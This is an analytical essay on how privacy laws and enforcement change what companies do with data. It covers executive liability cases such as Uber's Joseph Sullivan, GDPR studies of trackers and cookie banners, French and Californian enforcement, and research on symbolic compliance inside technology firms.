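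Managers are often punished for false accounts. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% had faced criminal charges. Executives have not been punished on that scale over privacy, so π in the formula is probably much lower for them.

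### Bank managers in Britain and New England

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after the financial crisis had led to very few penalties for individuals. Each bank must tell regulators in writing which senior manager is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the area where it happened for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank may not pay the fine or insure the manager against it.

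The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation of the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. This is weak evidence that conduct improved, because firms had little reason to tell their own regulator otherwise, and managers may sincerely think they behave better than they do.

The early fall in fines on the industry can have had little to do with the regime, even though fines look like a more objective measure. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, imposed £905 million of fines in 2015 and only £22 million in 2016, as its large cases over rigged interest and exchange rates were coming to an end. Fines in any year also mostly reflect what firms did several years before.

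Penalties for managers have been few and fairly small. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million for the same failure.

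Better evidence on conduct comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. States passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Some bankers therefore had less to lose than others for reasons unrelated to their banks. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares the two groups. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s.

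The study has a strong design and measured what bankers did rather than what they said. However, those bankers ran small local banks, and their losses followed automatically when a bank failed, whereas an executive at Meta faces a remote chance that a prosecutor will prove what he knew. The study supports the idea that personal losses can restrain managers, but only when the losses are likely and nobody else will cover them.

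### Drizly and Uber

The FTC has tried imposing a privacy duty on an executive that still applies if he changes companies. In 2022 it accused Drizly, an alcohol delivery company owned by Uber, of poor security that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. It also named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, alleging that he had failed to put a senior executive in charge of security. The resulting order covers Rellas for ten years. He must make sure that any other business he runs has a security programme if it collects data on more than 25,000 people. The same duty applies if he becomes a senior officer responsible for security at such a business.

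Uber closed Drizly in 2024, so a duty on the company alone would have had little effect after that. The duty on Rellas is mild, since it requires what a careful chief executive would do anyway and applies only if he takes a post it covers. Wilson supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas, because she thought the FTC was substituting its own judgement about a company's priorities for the company's. No later test of the clause seems to have become public.

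Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, suffered much more. According to the appeal judges' opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan joined Uber in 2015, when the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach there, and he testified to the agency about Uber's security. In October 2016 hackers got in by a very similar route and took data that included some 600,000 people's names and driving licence numbers.

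Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he misled Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, about what the hackers had taken. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

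A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, as The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reported. On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 because Uber did have such a duty and the jury must have found that he caused Uber to break it. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)).

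Sullivan was convicted of hiding the breach, so his case is little evidence of the risk executives face for running a weak privacy programme. Courts have been reluctant to hold executives liable just because they are in charge. The law firm ZwillGen noted that a federal judge dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg as a corporate officer in the litigation over harm to young users. The firm also noted that courts rarely rule on such claims when the FTC brings them, because most FTC cases settle.

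### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 can make managers of online platforms criminally liable. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information under the Act, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company withholds information or gives false answers, and that manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years. A manager also commits a crime if the company ignores certain orders to protect children and the manager agreed to this or was negligent.

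Ofcom has relied on fines so far. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that it had issued 31 fines to 11 companies, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two companies had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. The letter mentions no prosecutions of managers. The committee had not asked about them, so this does not prove there were none, but a prosecution would have been big news.

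Most of the companies fined were small and based overseas. Griffiths wrote that some had deliberately incorporated in places where public registers contain little information about them. Liability for a named manager works poorly against such companies because Ofcom may not be able to identify the people who run them or bring them to court. It should work better against large platforms with British offices, but Griffiths expected those platforms to be more likely to pay their fines anyway. He had told the committee that an $18 billion figure, apparently Meta's settlement with the American states, brought safety "into people's eyeline in the executive suites". If he is right, a very large company fine can get executives' attention without threatening them personally.

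### Scapegoats, recruitment and secrecy

Critics argue that prosecutors will punish whoever is easiest to convict. The Uber case gives this argument some support. Kalanick knew that the hackers had signed the agreement, but prosecutors did not charge him. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting its part and helping the government against Sullivan. At HealthSouth, too, the finance chiefs were convicted while Scrushy went free. In New Mexico, Judge Mathew blamed Facebook's poor investigation of apps on pressure from senior leaders over costs, yet only the company owes the $25 billion.

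Sullivan was himself at fault, since he helped to draft the agreement and misled his chief executive. But chief executives usually leave less evidence of what they knew. The British regime tries to solve this by deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong, which makes it harder for a chief executive to blame the security team afterwards.

Another worry is that good people will refuse the jobs that carry the most risk. Two security groups and an association of defence lawyers filed briefs in Sullivan's appeal. Security professionals grew more worried in 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the security chief of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. A judge threw out most of that case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest the next year.

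Evidence on recruitment comes mostly from company boards. Linck, Netter and Yang, in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (2009), studied more than 8,000 American companies. After the Act, insurance premiums for directors and officers doubled and directors' pay rose, especially at smaller companies. Boards grew, with fewer current executives and more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives. Companies could still fill these posts, but they had to pay more. A small company looking for a security chief might find the extra cost harder to afford, and security chiefs often have less insurance than directors.

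The most serious objection to personal liability is that frightened executives will hide problems or avoid learning about them. If ignorance is a defence, a chief executive has a reason not to ask. Fear of this kind of prosecution can hardly explain Sullivan's apparent concealment, because he was widely described as the first American executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a hack. His team worried about how the news would look to the FTC, which was investigating Uber rather than Sullivan himself.

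The effect probably depends on what the law punishes. A security chief who is liable for a breach has a reason to keep quiet about it, while one who is liable for lying to a regulator has a reason to speak up. The charges against Sullivan and the British information offences are both of the second kind. Zuckerberg's certification creates both incentives. He can truthfully sign the part about known failures as long as Facebook has told the FTC about them, which gives Facebook a reason to disclose them. But he must also certify that the programme complies in all material respects, which is harder to do once a manager has reported a serious gap.

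## What did privacy statutes change in practice?

Statutes are easier to study than orders against single companies. A new statute binds thousands of firms at once, most of them not accused of any wrongdoing, and researchers can compare them with similar firms that the law does not cover. Most of this research concerns the GDPR, which began to apply on 25 May 2018.

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. They measure something in both groups before and after the law, and calculate

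effect = (change in firms under the law) − (change in firms outside it)

If European firms' stored data grew from 100 units to 120 while similar American firms' grew from 100 to 150, the law's estimated effect would be −30 units. European firms would hold more data than before, but 20% less than the 150 units they would otherwise have reached. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the law. This assumption is harder to defend for the GDPR because the law also covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU, and few large websites or apps are entirely outside its reach.

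CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, adds that evaluators must be independent and must wait until a law has reached its full effect before judging it. Both points are fair, although a regulator has an interest in stressing how hard it is to measure the costs of its rules.

### Data storage

The clearest evidence that firms changed what they did with data comes from the records of a large cloud-computing company. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses these records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the US. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the EU firms stored about 26% less data and used about 15% less computing than the comparison implied they otherwise would have.

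The fall appeared in software, services and manufacturing. It also appeared among start-ups, which rarely keep their own servers, and among firms that used only one cloud company, so firms had probably not just moved the data elsewhere.

The researchers could measure the amount of data in gigabytes but could not see its contents, so they could not distinguish a firm that deleted old customer files from one that deleted duplicate product photographs. The study also excluded multinationals, so it provides no evidence about Meta or Google.

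### Tracking on websites

Most websites use outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive data about each visitor. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing to the sites as a French user. A week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites' connections to vendors had fallen by 15%, but they returned to their earlier level by the end of the year. Connections to advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% at first and were still 6% lower in December.

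The law's effect may have lasted despite the recovery. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and without the GDPR they might have ended 2018 with more. Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to test this. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared European and American users and estimated that the law removed about four trackers per publisher. Its strictest comparison, between European users of European sites and American users of sites outside Europe, gave an estimate of about three.

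Websites needed consent to place tracking cookies even before the GDPR, because an EU directive had required it since 2009. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study that followed websites under that directive for four years. About half placed cookies before getting consent, and that share did not fall. The GDPR tightened the wording on consent, but the biggest change for websites was the possible fine.

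Websites then made three-quarters of their cuts in vendors within two days of the deadline. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and most of the vendors came back. In the deterrence condition, the penalty (F) had risen sharply, but websites seem to have learned within months that the chance of incurring it (p) was low. Johnson and colleagues found that new privacy software explained less than 2% of the recovery, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that websites dropped vendors only while they installed consent software.

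Websites with a small share of European visitors made deeper cuts than those with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors gains little from tracking them but risks a fine based on all its revenue, so it has the strongest reason to comply.

### Tracking in apps

In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) found less change in phone apps. They collected nearly a million Android apps from Google's UK store in 2017 and another million in early 2020, then searched each app's code for the web addresses of known tracking companies.

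| Apps in Google's UK store | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tracker addresses | 9 | 11 |
| Median number of tracking companies | 5 | 5 |
| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Apps with no tracker | 11.6% | 8.6% |

The median number of tracking companies in a children's app fell slightly, from six to five. Otherwise the typical app contained as much tracking code as before, and the same few companies, led by Google and Facebook, supplied most of it.

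This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and Kollnig and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish what the GDPR caused. Tracking might have grown faster without the law. An address in an app's code also does not prove that the app sends data there. An app that now waits for consent would look the same as one that starts tracking immediately.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) got a slightly better result with a different measure. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they counted how many sensitive permissions each app requested, such as access to the user's location or contacts. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, but that trend had begun before it.

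### Consent banners and what happens after a refusal

The most familiar result of European privacy law is the pop-up asking visitors to accept cookies. European regulators generally require that refusing cookies be as easy as accepting them. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading brands of consent software. Only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements.

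One experiment tested why a website might break the consent rules. Forty volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them different consent banners as they browsed. When the banner's first page had no button for refusing, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but later experiments by other researchers found increases of 13 to 30 points. A website that hides the button can therefore track many more people.

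*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey covering about 254,000 websites in 31 countries, found some improvement. In most studies from around 2020, fewer than 10% of banners let people refuse on the first screen, compared with 45% in this survey. Among banners with tick boxes, the share with boxes ticked in advance, which the GDPR explicitly rules out as consent, fell from about half to 17%. These trends are rough because the studies sampled different websites. Only 15% of banners in the 2025 survey passed all the basic tests, which covered a refuse button as prominent as the accept button, no boxes ticked in advance and a way to choose between purposes.

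A website can offer a refuse button and still track visitors who click it. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built software that visits a website, clicks the refuse button on its cookie banner, browses a few pages and records which cookies appear. They ran it on about 97,000 websites popular in Europe. About 57% of banners had no option to refuse. Among websites that did have one, 65.4% probably collected data for advertising or analytics after the software had refused.

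Multiplying these figures suggests that only about 15% of websites with banners both offered a refusal and respected it. The software uses machine learning to classify cookies by purpose, so it will have misclassified some websites, but only large errors would change this conclusion. Popular websites were more likely to show a refuse button but also more likely to ignore refusals, apparently because they had put more work into the part of compliance that visitors can see.

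### France's cookie campaign

If websites complied less because no fines came, stricter enforcement should have changed their behaviour again. France offers the best test. The French regulator, CNIL, published new cookie guidelines in October 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to adapt. It then checked 125 websites and sent 94 orders to comply, closing the cases once the websites had fixed the problems. It fined the largest companies, including Google, Facebook and Amazon, without first ordering them to comply, and had imposed €421 million in cookie fines by the end of 2022.

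CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) followed the 1,000 most popular websites in France. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%. A CNIL official told MLex that the share of users who refuse or manage cookies had roughly doubled, to about 40%, and that the turning point came with the guidelines and the first sanctions.

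This is encouraging, but CNIL was evaluating its own work and did not compare France with another country. Part of the fall might have happened anyway, because some browsers had begun to block third-party cookies during those years and advertisers were looking for other ways to track people.

The 2025 banner survey, an independent check, found that 63% of banners in France had a refuse option, compared with 45% across all 31 countries, and that 23% passed the basic tests, compared with 15%. But French websites may already have been better before the campaign.

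CNIL has since dealt with refuse buttons that do not work. Cookie Information, a company that sells consent software, describes a €150 million French fine on the fashion retailer SHEIN in 2025. SHEIN's site had a "Reject all" button, but clicking it did not stop new cookies, which an inspector who looked only at the banner would have missed.

### Strict and lenient regulators

Based on the same survey's country totals, about 18% of banners passed the basic tests in countries where regulators had issued guidance and imposed fines, compared with about 11% elsewhere. But there were large exceptions. Slovakia had the second-highest pass rate, 25%, despite not being in the stricter group, while the Netherlands, which was in that group, had a rate of only 9%.

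Nouwens and colleagues then tried to separate the influences statistically. Guidance raised compliance by 2.8 percentage points, and fines had no detectable effect. They warn against concluding that fines do not work, since no complete record of fines exists and they did not account for how large or recent each fine was.

The calculation may also understate the effect of enforcement, because it adjusted for which brand of consent software each website used, and enforcement may work partly through that software. If a fine in one country leads a supplier to add a refuse button to its standard banner, the calculation attributes the change to the supplier instead of the fine.

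The supplier of a website's banner software made far more difference to whether the banner passed the tests than anything regulators had done. About 65% of banners from Shopify, which runs online shops, passed, compared with 4% of those from Osano. The three largest suppliers provided more than 42,000 of the surveyed banners. A regulator that got those three to change their default designs could reach more websites than it could inspect.

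It is also hard to say which regulators are strict. Critics have long called Ireland the bottleneck of European enforcement, because most of the big American companies have their European base there and major cases have moved slowly. Yet DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) ranks Ireland as the top enforcer, in a year when European fines came to about €1.2 billion. A few enormous fines can follow years of delay, so both can be true. Neither is much of a guide to ordinary Irish websites, whose banners did better than average, at 20%. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025) describes large differences between countries in penalty law, staffing and how regulators see their role.

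We still seem to lack a convincing estimate of how a GDPR fine affects firms that were not fined. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined what happened after CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019. But it measured website use rather than compliance, and it could not separate the fine's effect from existing trends. Privacy research has no study as good as the one on workplace safety press releases.

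### California's right to opt out

American state laws mostly let companies collect data until someone objects. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, gave people the right to stop businesses from selling their data. The state's attorney general could start enforcing the act that July.

Shortly before then, the non-profit Consumer Reports asked volunteers to opt out at 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Its report *California Consumer Privacy Act: Are Consumers' Digital Rights Protected?* (2020) found that at 42.5% of the brokers, at least one of three testers could not find the legally required link. A year after enforcement began, the attorney general announced that 75% of businesses notified of a violation had fixed it within the 30 days the law then allowed. This result is similar to the French experience with orders to comply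 and has the same weakness, since it covers only businesses that the regulator had contacted.

California also requires businesses to obey the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that opts a person out everywhere at once. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. More than a year later, Zimmeck and colleagues sent the signal to over 11,000 websites and read the codes that many websites use to record a visitor's choice (*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, 2025). Slightly fewer than half of the websites with a readable code recorded an opt-out.

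These figures show that many websites still ignored a signal with legal force after a well-publicised case about it. They cannot show how much enforcement achieved, because nobody seems to have measured compliance with the same Californian duty in the same way before and after enforcement.

Full compliance would also help only the people who opt out, and hardly anyone used the advertising industry's own opt-out. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that American websites still carry much denser tracking than European ones, and attributes this to American laws that rely on people opting out.

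### YouTube and children's videos

A settlement with one company can affect thousands of businesses that depend on it. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations by the FTC and New York that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. From January 2020, creators had to say whether their videos were made for children. On videos that were, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements and switched off comments and some other features.

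*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) compared children's channels with others, before and after the change, among about 5,000 of the top American channels. The children's channels produced 13% less content, and some creators turned to videos for older audiences. Views of children's channels fell by 22%, and the largest channels gained a bigger share of the remaining views. The pandemic began two months after the change and may have affected children's viewing differently from adults', which could bias the comparison.

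Here the law clearly changed what a company did with data, because YouTube could apply the rule to every labelled video in its own software. The weakness was that it relied on creators to label their videos correctly. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children and so allowed targeted advertising on them.

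The study measured what children and creators lost, but nobody has put a comparable figure on what children gained from less tracking. A parent might also be happy with 13% fewer videos, depending on which ones disappeared.

### What the GDPR cost

Most research on the GDPR's costs has the same imbalance, because lost sales and missing apps are easier to count than the harm that people avoided.

Economists had feared that privacy law would strengthen the largest companies, and at first it did. When websites cut vendors in May 2018, they tended to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues found that a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17% within a week. Most of that increase, like most of the fall in vendors, had disappeared by the end of the year, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before. Kollnig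 and colleagues found almost no change in concentration among tracking companies in apps.

The largest estimated harm is the loss of apps. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches fell by 47%. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The missing launches matter more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as launches did. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how people choose between apps to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they get from the app market.

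The estimate depends heavily on the model and leaves out the value of better privacy. The GDPR covers any app with European users, so the study had no unaffected apps for comparison. Launches fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's own rules probably doesn't explain that drop, but the study has no similar check for the apps that disappeared. In its survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those shares are smaller than the market figures might suggest, though the survey missed developers who had left the business.

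Demirer and colleagues estimated the GDPR's cost to ordinary firms by treating it as if it were a tax on storing data. They measured how firms respond to changes in storage and computing prices, then calculated how large a tax would explain the shift they saw after 2018. They estimated it at 22% on average and 28% for software firms, with larger increases for smaller firms. Because most firms spend little of their budget on data, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across the EU industries they studied, these increases total about €18 billion a year.

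Other studies point to lost revenue and investment. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites Adobe data showing a 12% fall in page views and online sales, although websites may simply have stopped recording some visitors who refused consent. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* describes research finding that venture capital fell most for data-related companies and for new ventures that had never raised money.

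### The EU's plans to loosen the GDPR

These costs have become part of a political argument. In a September 2025 speech, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20%. That November, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR.

The Commission's version would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person. Companies would have to report data breaches to regulators only when the risk to people is high, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They could also train AI systems on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. A separate proposal would exempt more small and medium-sized firms from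 keeping detailed records.

Some cookie rules would become stricter. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click and could not ask again for six months. They would eventually have to obey a signal from the browser, as in California, though media companies would be exempt.

The Commission expects its wider package of digital reforms to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Supporters can point out that small firms bear more of the burden, and that consent banners do little for privacy because most websites design them badly. Opponents, including the EU's data protection authorities, object most to the new definition of personal data, because information outside it loses all GDPR protection. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, warns that the changes for AI training could weaken people's rights and lead to even fewer fines.

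The evidence supports some of these changes better than others. Draghi's figure matches the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but their study also found that total costs rose by less than 1%, which is a weak argument for narrowing the whole law. Lighter record-keeping for small firms fits the finding that they faced the largest cost increases. A browser signal would spare people the banners, but California's experience suggests that many websites will ignore it unless regulators check how sites respond to it.

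### Visible and hidden duties

| Duty | Who can notice a breach | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a refuse button | Any visitor | Rose from under 10% of banners to 45% |
| No boxes ticked in advance | Any visitor | Fell from about half to 17% |
| Respect a refusal | Someone with testing software | About 65% of websites with a refuse option probably ignored it |
| Limit tracking in apps | Someone who inspects the code | Little change from 2017 to 2020 |
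| Keep less data | Mostly the firm itself | European firms stored 26% less than the comparison implied |

Duties that anyone can check seem to have worked better, and the deterrence condition helps to explain why. A regulator can find a missing button in seconds, and a competitor, journalist or annoyed customer can report it, so the chance of punishment is higher for the same fine. A visible duty is also usually clearer, which leaves a firm less room to argue that it complied and less fear of being punished by mistake.

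Making a violation easy to see does not ensure compliance. More than half of consent banners still lacked a refuse button years after the GDPR took effect, because regulators could act against only a tiny share of websites and leaving the button out let websites collect a lot more data. If regulators enforce only the visible duties, a website can also add the button but ignore the clicks, which satisfies a casual inspector and preserves its revenue.

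Data storage is the main exception, since outsiders can hardly see it. Firms may have stored less data because the GDPR made it more expensive to hold. Each extra file needs protection, may have to be found when a customer asks for it, and adds to the damage if hackers break in. A legal duty that makes an unwanted practice more expensive can work even if inspectors don't notice every violation.

The poor results for hidden duties come from the few that outsiders found a way to test. Those few do not include a large platform's duty to use data only for the purpose it stated.

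## Do legal duties produce real safeguards or paperwork?

Regulators can seldom see how a large platform uses data on its own servers, so lawmakers often require companies to monitor themselves. The GDPR and the FTC's 2020 order on Facebook both do this. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, the law professor Ari Waldman counted more than fifty American proposals for comprehensive privacy laws within three years, all of which combined rights for individuals with internal compliance.

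A company can meet a duty like this with a department that changes products or with one that mostly produces documents. Both kinds will have a senior officer, a training course and a folder of completed reviews. Researchers who studied companies from the inside reached very different conclusions about which kind the law tends to produce.

### Privacy officers with influence

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies. Several had no privacy rules in important areas, and some ignored the rules they did have. Smith blamed the vagueness of American law, because executives who could not tell what it required did nothing until outsiders forced them to act.

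Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, returned to the subject about 15 years later in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* and found that vagueness could help. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. The officers said that statutes set only a minimum. They thought more about what customers would expect and how to keep their trust. They belonged to senior management, so they could raise privacy while the company was still deciding what to build.

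Vague law had helped put privacy officers in senior positions. A junior lawyer can handle a detailed rule, but nobody could look up what the FTC would consider unfair the following year. Companies needed people who followed the agency's cases and could guess what it would do next, and the officers spent about half their time with regulators, campaigners and other outsiders. One officer's bosses had asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means".

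Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, found that companies handled privacy very differently across countries that had all implemented the same EU directive. Spanish companies mostly treated privacy as a matter of following detailed rules, and their data protection officers worked apart from the rest of the business. German officers had a wider role and spread their expertise through the company. French companies were closer to the Spanish pattern but had begun to change.

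American companies probably started to take privacy seriously because regulators had begun to enforce the law. Vagueness alone cannot explain the change, since the law was still vague when Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews. The FTC took up privacy in the late 1990s, and some privacy officers had their jobs because it had brought cases against their employers. States had also begun to require companies to disclose data breaches, which brought bad publicity. If this is right, a vague duty gives privacy staff influence only when executives think that misjudging what it requires could be expensive.

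The whole project included more than 60 interviews between 2008 and 2012, mostly in person and about two hours long. IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* says the research covered five countries and also included engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators. But the main interviewees were a small elite, nine leading privacy professionals by Waldman's count. Bamberger and Mulligan had looked for people whom others imitate, nearly all at large firms, and said that their method could not show what companies in general do.

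A bigger problem is that these officers were describing their own influence. Bamberger and Mulligan checked some of what the officers said against internal documents and conversations with managers and engineers, but did not measure whether the companies collected less data or used it more carefully.

### How companies come to define the law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied American discrimination law, thought vague duties usually ended in symbolic compliance. When a law bans discrimination without saying exactly what an employer must do, managers and their advisers fill the gap with policies, training courses and complaint offices. They describe the law to colleagues as a risk to manage, so attention moves from preventing unfair treatment to avoiding lawsuits. The measures come to look like good practice as more employers adopt them, and judges then accept them as evidence that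 an employer obeyed the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this process, through which employers largely write the standard that courts apply to them, legal endogeneity.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had treated workers fairly merely because it had anti-discrimination measures. This was most likely when the worker had little power, or when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

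Court opinions are an unusual sample, because most disputes settle or never reach a judge. A judge's deference to a policy also does not prove that the policy failed. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested whether such policies work, using data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations did the least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for progress did the most, and it also made the training work better. So some internal measures worked, but judges who checked only whether a programme existed could not tell which ones.

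Most FTC cases settle, so courts rarely rule on privacy programmes. In privacy, the deference therefore comes mainly from regulators and legislators. The safe harbor for children's apps is one example, and the FTC's acceptance of PwC's assessments of Facebook may be another.

### Inside technology companies

Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy. It draws on interviews and a survey of people at technology companies and their suppliers, on industry conferences, webinars and articles, and on a 20-month project of interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. Waldman found that privacy staff often described their task as reducing the company's legal risk. They had wide freedom to interpret vague rules. Clear rules often required a process, and suppliers sold software that could generate the records, so a company could have a complete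 set of documents without having changed a product.

Many engineers made privacy decisions as they went along and put speed and efficiency first. Some thought privacy meant only encryption, or giving users notice and a choice, and some thought it was somebody else's job. So a privacy officer could write a careful policy about customers' trust that never reached the people writing the code.

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* extended this work to nearly four years. It argues that managers can weaken a privacy team without opposing privacy, by cutting its budget, placing it low in the hierarchy or keeping it away from product teams. A start-up executive in New York admitted that "privacy isn't at front of mind" for someone trying to succeed in the business. But many of the staff believed they were protecting users, and Waldman thought they had gradually come to mistake completing paperwork for protecting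 them.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing Waldman's book for Jotwell, put the number of interviews at 125 and highlighted what Waldman calls the "access trap". Privacy staff learn to choose their battles, because colleagues will stop inviting them to meetings if they object too often. An officer can then attend every important meeting because she rarely objects. If so, the access that impressed Bamberger and Mulligan is weak evidence of influence without evidence of what the officer has managed to stop.

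Waldman's research has limits. Interviewees often recommended other interviewees, which can produce a group of like-minded people, although Waldman also recruited at conferences and through mailing lists. Most of the engineers insisted on anonymity, so their accounts are hard for others to check. Waldman also had no comparison group, and a company with a weak privacy team may still treat data better than it would with no team.

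Other privacy specialists have objected to the conclusions. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes the privacy lawyer Al Gidari, who called it "a false conclusion" to say that assessments do not work. Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, thought many privacy programmes were generally good but that the critique needed an answer. Solove has a financial interest because his company sells privacy training, but he is also a leading privacy scholar.

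Bamberger and Mulligan talked mostly to senior officers, while Waldman also talked to lower-level engineers, so both could be describing the same companies accurately. They agree that vague law leaves the decision to people inside the company, but disagree about whose interests those people serve. Interviews cannot settle that disagreement, because almost everyone interviewed claims to care about privacy.

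### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Pollution research again offers better data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when sites that had promised to police themselves actually did so. In the study, regulatory surveillance mainly means inspections of the site and its competitors.

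Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The first result fits the deterrence condition, because inspections raise the chance of getting caught. The second fits less well, because a calculating company should respond to threats. One explanation is that a company that volunteers under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and making the promise is enough. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summed up the findings by saying that regulators' "watchful eyes" mattered more than "their shaking fists". The article also quotes the more traditional view that heavier punishment improves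 compliance. The two views are compatible, because companies could soon ignore an inspector who had no power to punish them.

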